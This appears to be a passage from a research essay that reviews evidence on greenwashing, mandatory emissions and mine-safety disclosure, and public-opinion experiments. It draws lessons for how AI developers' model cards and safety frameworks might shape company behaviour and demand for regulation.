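Companies that joined the registry differed from those that didn't, so comparing the two groups' emissions doesn't by itself show that joining took the place of cutting emissions. Participants tended to be large companies under strong pressure from regulators, while the utilities that stayed out were more likely to be shrinking, and a utility that generates less electricity usually burns less fuel. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity. This is some evidence against the claim that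 joining made companies neglect emissions cuts, and equally against the claim that public reporting made them cut more.

In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (2014), Kim and Lyon looked more closely at the participants, which included 54 utilities between 1995 and 2003. They worked out actual emissions from the fuel figures that utilities file with federal regulators. A company officer has to certify those figures, an accountant has to check them, and false ones can bring penalties. The registry had none of these safeguards. For each company and year they calculated

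X = (R − A) / R

where R is the reduction the company reported and A is the reduction it actually made. A company that reports a cut of 100 tonnes and makes a cut of 60 scores 0.4. If its emissions rose by 20 tonnes, A is −20 and the score is 1.2. A company that reports 100 after cutting 150 scores −0.5, because it has understated its achievement, which Kim and Lyon call brownwashing.

Many of the utilities reported accurately. The median gap was 5.5 per cent and the average was 2.5 per cent, with many companies close to zero and a good number below it. These gaps are much smaller than the combined totals from 2011 showed. Large companies dominate those totals, whereas the median and average count each company equally, so a few large utilities could have done much of the exaggerating. The later study also included only reductions at sources the companies owned.

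The direction of the error depended on whom the company most needed to please. Growing utilities, which needed permits for new and expanded plants, exaggerated more. Kim and Lyon cite research showing that regulators issue such permits more readily to companies that have taken voluntary environmental action, especially through government programmes. They also cite research finding that regulators inspect these companies less often. If so, participation in a voluntary scheme was already replacing some official checking, which may be sensible when the company has done the work but is a mistake when it has only filled in the form.

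Utilities in states that had deregulated their electricity markets tended to understate their reductions. Deregulation removed the guarantee of a fair return on investment, so these companies had to worry more about shareholders, who don't always welcome environmental spending. Kim and Lyon cite a study in which share prices fell by about 1 per cent when companies announced voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases. Low profits made the understatement worse. They estimate that in a deregulated market, a one-billion-dollar fall in net income was associated with 15.7 per cent more under-reporting.

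Reports were closer to the truth where outside attention was greater. In a state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, each additional 1 per cent of growth would go with 63.2 per cent more exaggeration. At the average membership, 1.7 people per thousand, the figure falls to 22.6 per cent. No state has zero members, so the larger number is an extrapolation, and places with many environmentalists differ in other ways. But enforcement records and politicians' voting records showed the same pattern.

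Brownwashing, in which a company understates its environmental work, complicates the argument about substitution. A critic who relies on the company's document will give the company too little credit.

Companies also hoped that disclosing to the registry would influence the law. In 1993 consultants advised that a voluntary effort "may delay regulatory action", which shows that delaying regulation was a recognised motive for joining. The US Energy Information Administration wrote in 2005 that taking part could also give a company grounds to ask for credit for its early reductions under a future programme. Kim and Lyon didn't test whether the registry delayed any rule.

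### What happened to the targets for 2020

A promise for a future year is harder to check than a report on the past, at least until that year arrives. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting emissions by 2020. They later published the research in *Nature Climate Change* as *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025).

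| Outcome | Companies | Share of all companies | News coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% | 3 companies |
| Stopped reporting on the target or moved it | 320 | 31% | None found |

The airline Finnair belongs to the last kind, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2017 it announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17 per cent from the 2013 level. In 2020, its financial statements omitted that target and included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

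Because some companies reported no outcome, the published results understate how often companies missed their targets. Among those that did report, only about 12 per cent had failed. The researchers then examined 117 of the companies whose targets had disappeared, all of which had promised to reduce total emissions, and found that 63 per cent would have missed. If the rest of the companies whose targets disappeared failed at the same rate, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 per cent, missed their targets.

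Most of the companies did meet their targets, which is some evidence in favour of publishing them. But many of the targets were modest, and the pandemic cut travel and production in 2020, so some companies may have reached theirs without trying. We also don't know how many would have made the same reductions without announcing a target.

Companies that missed their targets did little to publicize the failure. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. In 26 of these reports, the company acknowledged that it had not fully reached the target, and only 16 reports used plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about the failure. The three companies that journalists covered had all already admitted the failure in their own reports, which suggests that the journalists relied on the companies for the information.

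Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. Lu and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading, and no significant harm to the companies' environmental ratings or press coverage. Shareholders didn't submit more proposals either. Yet announcing a new target brought wide coverage, and rating agencies treated it as good news. In the terms of the break-even example, companies received the reward R when they announced a target, and the penalty P for missing it was close to zero.

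The episode is also evidence against unravelling, at least for promises of this kind. Readers should have treated a vanished target as a likely failure, and they would usually have been right, but few people seem to have noticed that the targets had gone. Some investors may have thought the targets too unimportant to affect share prices. If so, they weren't deceived, but they weren't enforcing the promises either.

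An AI developer's dated commitment is likewise useful only if somebody keeps a copy and checks it later. A company that replaces an old safety commitment with a more ambitious one may deserve praise, but readers should still ask what happened to the old one.

### How researchers measure greenwashing

Most measures of greenwashing are gaps between two scores, one for what a company discloses and one for how it performs. To make the scores comparable, researchers often express each as a distance from the average company, then subtract performance from disclosure. A company that ranks high on disclosure and low on performance counts as a greenwasher.

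Because this procedure makes the gaps average zero, a large share of companies, often about half, will be classified as greenwashers even if every one of them is honest. If all the companies doubled their exaggerations, the scores might not change. We can use such a measure to rank companies against each other, but not to determine how common greenwashing is or whether it is increasing.

An error in either score also shows up as a gap between them. If a database overstates a company's pollution, the company will appear to have exaggerated its environmental performance. Kim and Lyon's registry measure avoids much of this problem because both of its figures are in tonnes, but it divides by the reported reduction, which can give a higher score to a smaller exaggeration. A company that claims a cut of 1 tonne while its emissions rise by 50 scores 51, whereas one that claims a cut of 100 tonnes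 and cuts nothing scores 1, even though the first overstated its cut by 51 tonnes and the second by 100.

Rulings by a court or regulator that a company's environmental claim was false would be firmer evidence, but few studies use them. Such rulings are scarce, and they are a skewed sample because they cover only companies that someone investigated and exclude most of those that misled people with true statements. Boiral's news events are a useful compromise, since each is a specific event that a reader can look up.

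A better measure of greenwashing still wouldn't settle whether publishing reports leads companies to do less environmental work. A company that published a glowing report and polluted heavily might have polluted just as much, or even more, without the report. Researchers can follow similar companies over time as some begin to publish and others don't, but if companies choose when to publish, their reasons may also explain any change in their pollution.

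## Natural experiments: what compulsory disclosure changes, and for which readers

A law that requires some companies to publish from a fixed date but exempts similar ones removes much of this problem. Researchers compare how much each group changed over the same years and attribute the difference to the law, provided the two groups were following similar trends before it took effect.

Compulsory disclosure laws appear to have reduced emissions in Britain, at least for a while, and injuries in American mines. In France, about half of the private companies required to publish did not do so.

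### Carbon figures in British annual reports

Since late 2013, listed British companies have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, though the rule doesn't require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies from other western European countries between 2009 and 2018. Its figures come from the European carbon market, where large plants must report emissions and accredited outsiders verify them, so the measure is the same for both groups, before and after the rule.

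Emissions figures for each plant were already public. The new rule only saved readers from having to match plants to their owners and add up each company's emissions. Even so, the British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others'. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10 per cent, so the companies weren't simply doing less business.

The cut seems to have cost them little. Gross margins, the share of sales revenue left after production costs, didn't change significantly. Production costs rose by about 10 per cent in the simplest comparison, but the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustments for company size and other differences. With only 24 affected companies, the study could easily have missed a modest cost.

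The size of the cut is also uncertain. Downar and colleagues put it at 14 to 18 per cent in a 2020 draft. The published estimate leaves out plants that shut down temporarily, and including them roughly doubles the estimate. It also covers only emissions from a company's own plants, so a company that closed its on-site generator and bought electricity would appear to have cut emissions.

More importantly, the effect faded after about two years. British emissions dropped as soon as the rule applied, but the two groups' emissions later converged. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what large companies publish about AI risks, cites the 8 per cent cut as evidence that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. The cut does support that claim, but an AI developer might likewise make an effort in the first year of a new rule and then let the effort lapse.

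### Mine-safety records that were already public

On 5 April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. One of the state's senators, Jay Rockefeller, responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about banks. The section required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to list their mines' serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger and ordered miners out of an area, an American company also had to file a notice for investors within four business days.

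This information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, had published inspection results on its website since 2000, typically within a day. But few people visited the site, and its records were organised by mine. An investor in the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway who looked up the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming would have found the name Bridger Coal Company. To connect that company to Berkshire, the investor had to know that PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of it, that MidAmerican Energy owned PacifiCorp, and that Berkshire owned MidAmerican.

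*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) examined whether moving these facts into financial reports made mines safer. It compared the mines of the 151 companies that the law covered with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC, from 2002 to 2013. The figures here come from this draft; a journal published the study in 2017 as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*.

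Citations, the inspectors' written findings of violations, fell by 11 per cent per hour of inspection relative to the other mines. Serious injuries, meaning those that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by 13 per cent. That is roughly one fewer injury a year for every 500 workers.

Along with the safety gains, the amount of coal mined per hour of work fell by 7.1 per cent, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. This drop is evidence that the mines changed how they worked, since a crew that stops to secure a roof isn't digging coal. If the new paperwork had replaced safety work, we would expect injuries to have held steady or risen.

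There are other possible explanations, and the study tests several of them:

- Inspectors might have gone easier on the listed companies once a serious citation had to appear in a financial report. If they had been recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies didn't have to report, minor citations should have risen. They fell as well.
- Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. But after two fatal accidents in 2006, Congress passed a safety law that applied to every mine, and the two groups responded alike.
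- The listed companies might have sold their worst mines to private owners. The researchers found no sign of this, although the companies did become slightly more likely to close their most dangerous mines.

The researchers also looked at how investors responded to orders about imminent danger.

| Event | Average share-price change, adjusted for the market |
|---|---|
| Before the law: order on the inspectorate's website only (five days) | Close to zero |
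| After the law: order on the website and in a notice to investors (five days) | −0.70% |
| A company's first notice, where it filed several (two days) | −2.02% |
| Its later notices (two days) | −0.55% |

Mutual funds, whose holdings are public, reduced their stakes by 0.7 per cent more in quarters with an order on the website than in quarters without one. That reduction more than doubled when the company also filed a notice. Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible cut their stakes by 15.7 per cent more than other funds did, but there were few such funds and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

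The same kind of fact had no detectable effect on prices when it was published on a little-visited website, but some effect when it was published through a channel investors already watched. This contradicts the assumption behind unravelling that buyers take in all available information. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* attributes the difference partly to familiarity, since investors routinely read SEC filings.

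The share-price evidence is weaker than the injury evidence. Several of the price results are only marginally significant, and three-quarters of the companies never had to file an urgent notice. Investors may still have influenced those companies, because managers can fear a fall in the share price before it happens. But the law also put the safety record in front of senior executives every quarter, because they have to certify their companies' financial reports. Some may have acted out of embarrassment, or because they had never seen the figures side by side. Christensen and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so the readers who mattered most may have been the companies' own executives.

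### Reductions that existed only on paper

The Toxics Release Inventory is an experiment in compulsory disclosure, covering 581 chemicals according to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007). American manufacturers' reported releases fell by 34 per cent from 1987 to 1992, according to Tiefenbacher and Solecki in *Pollution Prevention*.

The 34 per cent fall is much larger than the fall in either of the other cases, but it is weaker evidence because there is no comparison group to show how far releases would have fallen anyway. Tiefenbacher and Solecki point out that preventing pollution also saved companies money on production and disposal, which would have given them a reason to do it even without the inventory.

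Some of the reductions may not have happened. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with measurements from government air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always match similar drops in the air. NISS's *EPA Toxic Release Inventory (Data Quality)* describes further oddities that statisticians found when they examined the database for the Environmental Protection Agency. Some factories' figures were flat for years and then changed tenfold, and in other cases the same amount seemed to move from one reporting category to another. A factory that reports 50 tonnes of solvent under a different category improves one figure without keeping any solvent out of the environment.

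Even an accurately reported reduction in toxic releases may only mean that a factory is producing less. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) presents a telephone survey, which tried to separate changes in the factories' operations from changes in their output.

These checks show that a company can respond to compulsory disclosure by changing the figure it reports instead of reducing its pollution, though they don't establish how much of the 34 per cent was real. Mine owners had less opportunity to alter their figures, because federal inspectors wrote the citations and concealing a serious injury could lead to prison.

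### A French law that half the companies ignored

A French law of 2010 requires organisations with more than 500 employees to publish a carbon report every few years, with targets for cutting emissions and a plan for reaching them. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) covers the 2,124 private companies that could be identified as subject to the law. Only 1,137 of them, about 53 per cent, filed a report between 2014 and 2021. Companies in carbon-intensive industries, whose emissions matter most, were less likely to file.

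Companies had little reason to obey the law. An amendment in December 2015 introduced a fine of €1,500, and the maximum rose to €10,000 only in 2019. Bourveau and colleagues found no evidence that anybody actively enforced the law. Companies had to post their reports on the national environment agency's website, which few people visited.

The reports that appeared often lacked detail. Nearly all set a target for emissions from the company's own operations, but 75 per cent of the plans for reaching those targets contained no numbers. Only 17 per cent of companies gave a date in their plans, and 2 per cent mentioned an outside audit. Companies whose plans contained numbers went on to make larger cuts. That fits the view that precise promises lead to more action than vague ones, but the companies that reported had in effect volunteered, and many were probably committed to cutting emissions already.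 Because reporting was in effect voluntary, the study also can't show what a well-enforced version of the law would have achieved.

### Why readers have to be able to respond

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) explains such differences by what readers and companies do after publication. According to Downar and colleagues' summary of the theory, disclosure works when readers act differently because of what they learn, and the company expects this and improves the figures it must publish next. Readers must therefore be able to use the information, and the company must notice when they do.

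In the mine case, fund managers could sell their shares, and executives watch their own company's share price closely. In France hardly anyone saw the reports, so companies noticed no response.

Graham, who co-wrote the book, applies its argument to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a response to the promises leading developers made to the White House in 2023. She warns that companies may publish information in a form people can't use, that busy consumers may have no real alternative or no time to switch, and that companies may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk even if customers leave. She also thinks useful disclosure takes years or decades to develop. American financial reporting began in 1933 and 1934 without a standard format and left out banks and railroads. It improved because investors found the figures useful, accountants and auditors had a stake in the system, and successive crises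 led Congress to strengthen it.

On this account, model cards should work best for harms that fall on the customer. A hospital choosing software to detect skin cancer can read the results by skin type and reject a model that does badly on dark skin, costing the developer a sale. But a company that buys a model to write code is in no more danger than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, so it has little reason to switch to a safer developer, however clearly the system card describes the risk. For such harms, the readers who can respond are more likely to be regulators, insurers, or the developer's own staff.

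### How much of this applies to AI

Greenhouse gas emissions are unusually easy to compare because companies can convert different gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and add them up. Downar and colleagues call them a relative exception among the social and environmental effects that companies report. AI safety has no such unit, so a developer can't meaningfully report a percentage reduction in how dangerous its models are.

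Mine safety doesn't have a single unit either, but inspectors could count violations and injuries. AI developers could also count some things, such as the share of traffic that passes through their weapons filters or the days they take to close a known gap. If Anthropic had been required to publish the share of traffic it filtered, someone would have had to measure it and might have noticed sooner that the filters weren't running on contractors' conversations. So the finding that publishing specific failures can reduce them may well apply to the parts of AI safety that people can count.

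The warnings from the Toxics Release Inventory apply even more easily to AI developers. Factories could change their figures by using a different category, even though they were reporting something as definite as a weight. A developer that chooses its own tests and definitions has more freedom. Grading can also shift once a grade has consequences. Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which restaurant inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary when they knew that customers would see the grades. Developers often grade their own models against their own capability thresholds, and they have more to lose from an unwelcome result than a restaurant inspector does.

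The documents are harder to use because they have no common format. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 large companies in early 2026 and found that developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination more often (85 per cent) than misalignment (15 per cent). The sample included only listed companies, so it left out several leading developers, such as Anthropic, whose August report has a chapter on misalignment. But a reader who wants to compare developers on a particular risk will often find that one of them hasn't discussed it.

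The effect of disclosure on rare disasters is harder to measure. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have never materialised, so there are no base rates, and that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to be a good guide to future ones. The mining study is evidence that disclosure reduces frequent failures, because ordinary violations and injuries fell, but it leaves open whether disclosure reduces catastrophic ones. Although Congress passed the law because of a disaster, researchers have counted only five mining disasters in the United States between 2000 and 2014, far too few to show whether the law prevents them. Injuries can fall in a mine while methane builds up behind a wall, and an AI developer can likewise have fewer embarrassing incidents while missing the one that would cause mass deaths.

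There are also few leading AI developers. Christensen and colleagues had injury records from more than 10,000 mines, and the typical mine still had no serious injury in a given year. Nobody will be able to detect a 13 per cent change among a handful of AI companies, especially if a disclosure law applies to all of them at once and leaves no comparison group. But readers have an easier job, since one journalist can follow every leading developer and no one has to trace a model through three layers of subsidiaries. The mining evidence about scattered records is therefore less relevant, except where a developer buries an important fact deep in a long document.

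Annual reports are less useful in AI because they may describe models that the company has already replaced. The mining law's four-day notice is a better precedent. The British evidence on speed is mixed. The companies responded in the first year, presumably with whatever measures were cheap and ready, but then lost their advantage. That pattern would be worrying in AI, where each new model may need new safeguards, and the decades of gradual improvement that Graham describes would be too slow.

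Finally, several of the leading developers were privately held when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample in December 2025. Christensen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private companies, because part of the effect probably came through the stock market. A private developer has investors, but no public share price that can drop on the day of a bad report. Among listed companies, share prices generally reacted more strongly to the danger notices when mining was the company's main industry, so a safety failure in one AI model might barely move the shares of a large company that earns most of its money from advertising.

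Other parts of the mining result depend less on the stock market. A law could require a private company's chief executive to certify a list of safety failures every quarter, and the executive would then have to read it. But the French experience suggests that private companies will often ignore a duty to publish if the fine is trivial and nobody checks.

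## Experiments on readers and writers: what the documents do to the people who use them

Lawmakers are more likely to pass a disclosure law with serious penalties, or a stricter rule, if voters and officials think companies are doing too little. Voluntary promises might weaken that pressure. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

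Modest programmes reduced demand for rules not only among voters but also among officials and activists, whom the researchers reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. This makes the result more worrying, since the activists and officials presumably knew more about such programmes than most people, who don't follow environmental policy closely.

If AI works similarly, the promise that sixteen companies made together in Seoul in 2024 should have reduced demand for regulation more than any one company's framework. It didn't end that demand, because California and other places have since passed laws. A reader who wants fewer rules because companies have taken on some of the work may be right, since voluntary steps can be quicker and cheaper than a law. She is mistaken only if the companies are doing less than she thinks, or would stop once the threat of a law had gone.

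A safety document can therefore mislead people into giving a company unearned credit or reduce demand for rules, and either effect can occur without the other. It may also make the people who write it more careful, but experimenters have studied this much less.

### Why demand for rules might fall

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, uses a simple formula for how citizens decide what rules they want:

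R = R(P(L), M(L))

A citizen's demand for more regulation depends on how much good she thinks it would do and how much she thinks it would cost companies to do more. The more she thinks companies already do voluntarily, the less good she expects more regulation to do, and the more she expects further effort to cost them. Both beliefs lower her demand.

Suppose a reader believes that AI developers block nine in ten dangerous requests. A law could deal only with the remaining tenth, and the companies have probably already made the cheapest fixes, so she sees little point in one. If she learns that they block only three in ten, a law looks more useful and less costly. Her demand for a law depends on what she believes about the companies, so a misleading document can lower it as much as an accurate one.

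The formula leaves out the possibility that a company's announcement draws attention to a problem. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of corporate changes such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The results suggest that announcing such changes can increase public support for legislation.

This finding is compatible with that of Malhotra and colleagues because the experiments asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. Both results could hold in AI. Published safety frameworks might make people more willing to support a law that requires every developer to publish one, but less willing to support a law that limits what developers can build.

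### Taking the company's word

Kolcava's experiment shows how readily readers accept a company's claims, and what happens when somebody disputes them. In late 2019 he surveyed 2,112 Swiss people of voting age. Some read about disposable plastic in shops and others about emissions from imported cars. Within each topic, he randomly assigned them to read one of three texts:

- a neutral description of a procedure in the Swiss parliament;
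- the companies' claims, for example that retailers would cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020;
- the same claims, followed by a magazine-style article that accused the companies of greenwashing.

People who read only the claims had no evidence that the companies would do what they promised, but they still rated the companies' environmental efforts significantly higher than people who read the neutral text did.

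The accusation reversed the effect of the companies' text, lowering readers' opinion after the text had raised it. The article on plastic argued that replacing it with paper doesn't help, because making paper takes more water, energy and chemicals. Readers couldn't check that claim or the companies' claims, so the experiment doesn't show that people can recognise a misleading claim unaided.

The table compares people who read both the claims and the accusation with people who read the neutral text. Answers are on a seven-point agreement scale.

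| Statement | Average change |
|---|---|
| The companies' voluntary measures substantially reduce the harm | −0.68 |
| Protecting the environment is not in the companies' economic interest | +0.48 |
| A new law should make companies report publicly on their reductions | No significant change |
| A law should drastically reduce use of the products | No significant change |

People's opinion of the companies' measures fell substantially, by about 41 per cent of a standard deviation, but their views on the law barely changed. Their support for compulsory reports was slightly higher, by 0.16 points, than among people who had read only the companies' claims, and the difference was marginally significant. With roughly 700 people reading each kind of text, the experiment would probably have detected a shift of 0.3.

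Part of the explanation may be that many people already wanted rules on plastic, which left less room for an increase. Readers of the article on plastic also put more responsibility on consumers, as if they had decided to make up for the shops' failings themselves. Kolcava suggests that this may have reduced their demand for government action. AI users can't make a model safer by changing what they buy, so an accusation against an AI developer might increase demand for rules more than these accusations did.

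The effects also differed by political views. People on the left and people with strong environmental views became less supportive of government intervention after reading the companies' claims, and the accusation only brought their support back to about the neutral group's level. On the right, support tended to rise after the claims, though not significantly, and rose further after the accusation. Kolcava didn't randomly assign political views, so something else about the groups may explain the difference. But if AI is similar, a developer's safety document may have the most effect on the people who would otherwise push hardest for a law, who are also the most likely to read it.

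### The feeling that enough has been done

People may also become less supportive of government action after thinking about their own efforts. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) reports survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 had led to a national campaign to save electricity. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes the main survey, of about 12,000 people. The half who ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken were about 13 per cent less likely than the rest to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

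Recording what they had done changed people's answers. The campaign itself doesn't explain the difference, because the survey came roughly four years after it and some people in the comparison group also read a description of the campaign but got no checklist, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

Werfel's explanation is that the list made people feel they had made enough progress. Those who filled it in rated individual action as more important than government action, and thought energy and the environment less of a national priority. Kubota reports several further results that bear on this:

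- A checklist with one very easy action on it had no effect.
- Ticking a box to say that recycling was important reduced support for the tax by 15 per cent, and by most among people who said they cared most about the environment.
- About 200 people from the comparison group later filled in a checklist. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.
- A test of whether people felt morally good about themselves, and so entitled to oppose the tax, was inconclusive.

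The recycling result is a problem for Werfel's explanation, because saying that recycling matters isn't progress. It is closer to a company publishing a statement of values. The third result is also weaker than it looks, because people chose how many boxes to tick, and those who ticked many may already have differed from the others.

Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar effect in New Zealand among 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Some owners first read about the importance of individual action on climate change, which reduced their support for climate policy. It was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policy.

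But the effect is far from universal. *Moderating spillover* found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that individuals, rather than industry, bore the policy's costs. Werfel asked about a tax that households would expect to pay at least part of. Most proposed AI rules would impose their direct costs on developers, so this kind of complacency may be weaker for AI regulation. Malhotra and colleagues did find less demand for rules on companies, but in response to the companies' actions rather than the respondents' own.

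How a small step is presented also affects support for larger ones. In American experiments, more people supported a carbon tax when they considered it first than when they first considered a cheap alternative, signing households up to green electricity by default. When the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve, support for the tax recovered, and people still liked the alternative just as much. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting pro-environmental behaviour as a step towards a larger goal.

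An AI developer could follow the same advice. Anthropic's framework already does this to some extent by setting the company's own plans beside stronger recommendations for the whole industry. Readers who notice the gap between the two may well conclude that the company's plans are not enough, but people who see only a headline about a new safety policy won't.

### From survey answers to behaviour

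Most of these experiments measure what people say shortly after reading a few paragraphs, when their answers have no consequences for them. The Swiss respondents also had to read more carefully than ordinary readers do. Kolcava hid the next-page button for 15 to 20 seconds and made anyone who failed a comprehension question reread the text. Few members of the public will read a system card that carefully, and they will see other news alongside whatever they do read. The measured effects on voters are therefore probably larger than the effects outside a survey.

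The gap between what people say in an experiment and what they do may be smaller for officials and activists, since reading about company programmes and responding to them is part of their work. But an official who tells a researcher that she would not seek a stricter rule might still act differently when she has to vote on one under pressure from colleagues and lobbyists.

For a company's document to affect the law, Kolcava says, it must change what citizens want, and politicians must then respond. His experiment tested only the first step, although he cites research showing that citizens' preferences do influence what governments take up. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports the effect in its title and comes closer to an actual decision, because it used a national referendum to examine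 the question. People voting in a real referendum have more reason to think about their answer than people asked about an imaginary law.

Werfel was cautious about predicting from his results, and told Kubota that it would be "way too strong" to apply them to someone who spends their life campaigning for environmental policy. People can also change their opinions without changing their conduct. The Swiss respondents' opinions of companies changed, but this had little effect even on the laws they said they wanted.

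### People who read AI documents

No published experiment appears to have given some people a frontier developer's system card or safety framework, given others nothing, and compared their trust in the company or support for regulation. The environmental experiments are the best available guide, but they tested short texts about familiar problems such as packaging. System cards are much longer and cover subjects that most readers have never encountered, so their effects may differ.

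Earlier research on model cards dealt with much smaller models and with readers who had a task to complete. In 2022, Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, some experts and some analysts with no training in machine learning, as they tried ordinary cards and interactive ones, which let readers test the model on their own examples. The interviews suggested that interactivity, plain language and visible warnings could help the analysts. Interactive cards also offer some protection against selective disclosure, because readers can try examples that the developer left out.

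But an analyst can quickly test whether a model that sorts customer reviews misreads sarcasm, while nobody can safely check a claim about biological weapons by trying a few requests. The interviews also had no control group, so they can't be used to measure how much more accurately people judged a model after reading its card.

The effect of model cards on downloads is more direct evidence of what readers do than their opinions are, although their choice to download a model may have nothing to do with safety.

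### What writing does to the writer

Defenders of publication expect people to think harder about a model's risks when they have to write them down. In another 2022 study, Nunes and colleagues examined whether filling in a model card leads developers to reflect on ethical questions. Their qualitative method is good for learning what developers think about as they write, but it can't establish whether they would have built a worse model without the card.

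Werfel's experiment gives reason to worry about the opposite effect, though he designed it for another purpose. His respondents wrote short reports on their own good conduct and were then less supportive of further action. A safety team that writes 186 pages about the safeguards it has installed might come to feel the same way. This is only an analogy, because Werfel measured support for a tax, not willingness to save more electricity, and a risk report also has to list weaknesses. A checklist of things people had failed to do might have had a very different result.

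In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument from the history of engineering disasters. They call AI auditing and documentation that focus on the model alone "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because developers adopt them without working out how they lead to safety. They warn that people may come to perform risk management for its own sake, while the effort goes into making the product more capable.

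One example is an American healthcare model that identified high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used each patient's healthcare costs to measure how ill the patient was. The US healthcare system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers could have filled in a model card honestly and reported accurate cost predictions for every racial group without noticing the problem. A card would have helped only if one of its questions had made them consider whether cost was the right thing to predict.

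Kroll and colleagues argue from cases and didn't measure how documentation affects the people who write it. They don't reject written procedures as such. They quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that it often takes an accident to get a precaution onto the list and make crews follow it. A pilot's checklist tells the crew what to do before take-off, whereas a model card mostly describes a model that already exists.

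A developer with many teams could test the effect on writers fairly easily. It could randomly assign half of them to draft their safety document before the decision to release a model and the rest to draft it afterwards. Reviewers who didn't know when each team had drafted its document would then count the faults each team had found and fixed. If the early writers fixed more, drafting the document early would have improved their safety work. If they fixed no more but felt more confident that their model was safe, the company would have good reason to worry about its own documents.

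## Studies of what the AI documents say and how they change

Researchers outside the companies can read what developers publish, though they can't run experiments that assign safety teams at random. Several groups have measured how much the documents cover and how firmly their promises bind the developer. One researcher has traced how those promises change between versions.

### How much developers disclose

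Almost every popular model now has a card, but many cards contain little about safety. The 2024 study by Liang and colleagues that linked cards to downloads examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most popular models on the same site in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words associated with particular risks and found terms for information security in 288 cards, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and for harmful bias in 183.

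A keyword search can't establish whether anyone tested for these dangers, because it would also count a card that reads "we have not tested this model for biological risks". Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe the tests or what went wrong in them.

They also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much its card covered. This is only weak evidence against the earlier finding that cards increase downloads, because all 500 models were already very popular, and it doesn't show much about what happens when an obscure model gains a good card. The company that wrote the card mattered more than popularity. Cards from Meta and Google used many of the safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

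*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure by the largest developers in more detail. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The items cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. They include how much water the final training run used, how the company protects the model's weights from theft, and whether it has published a policy for protecting whistleblowers.

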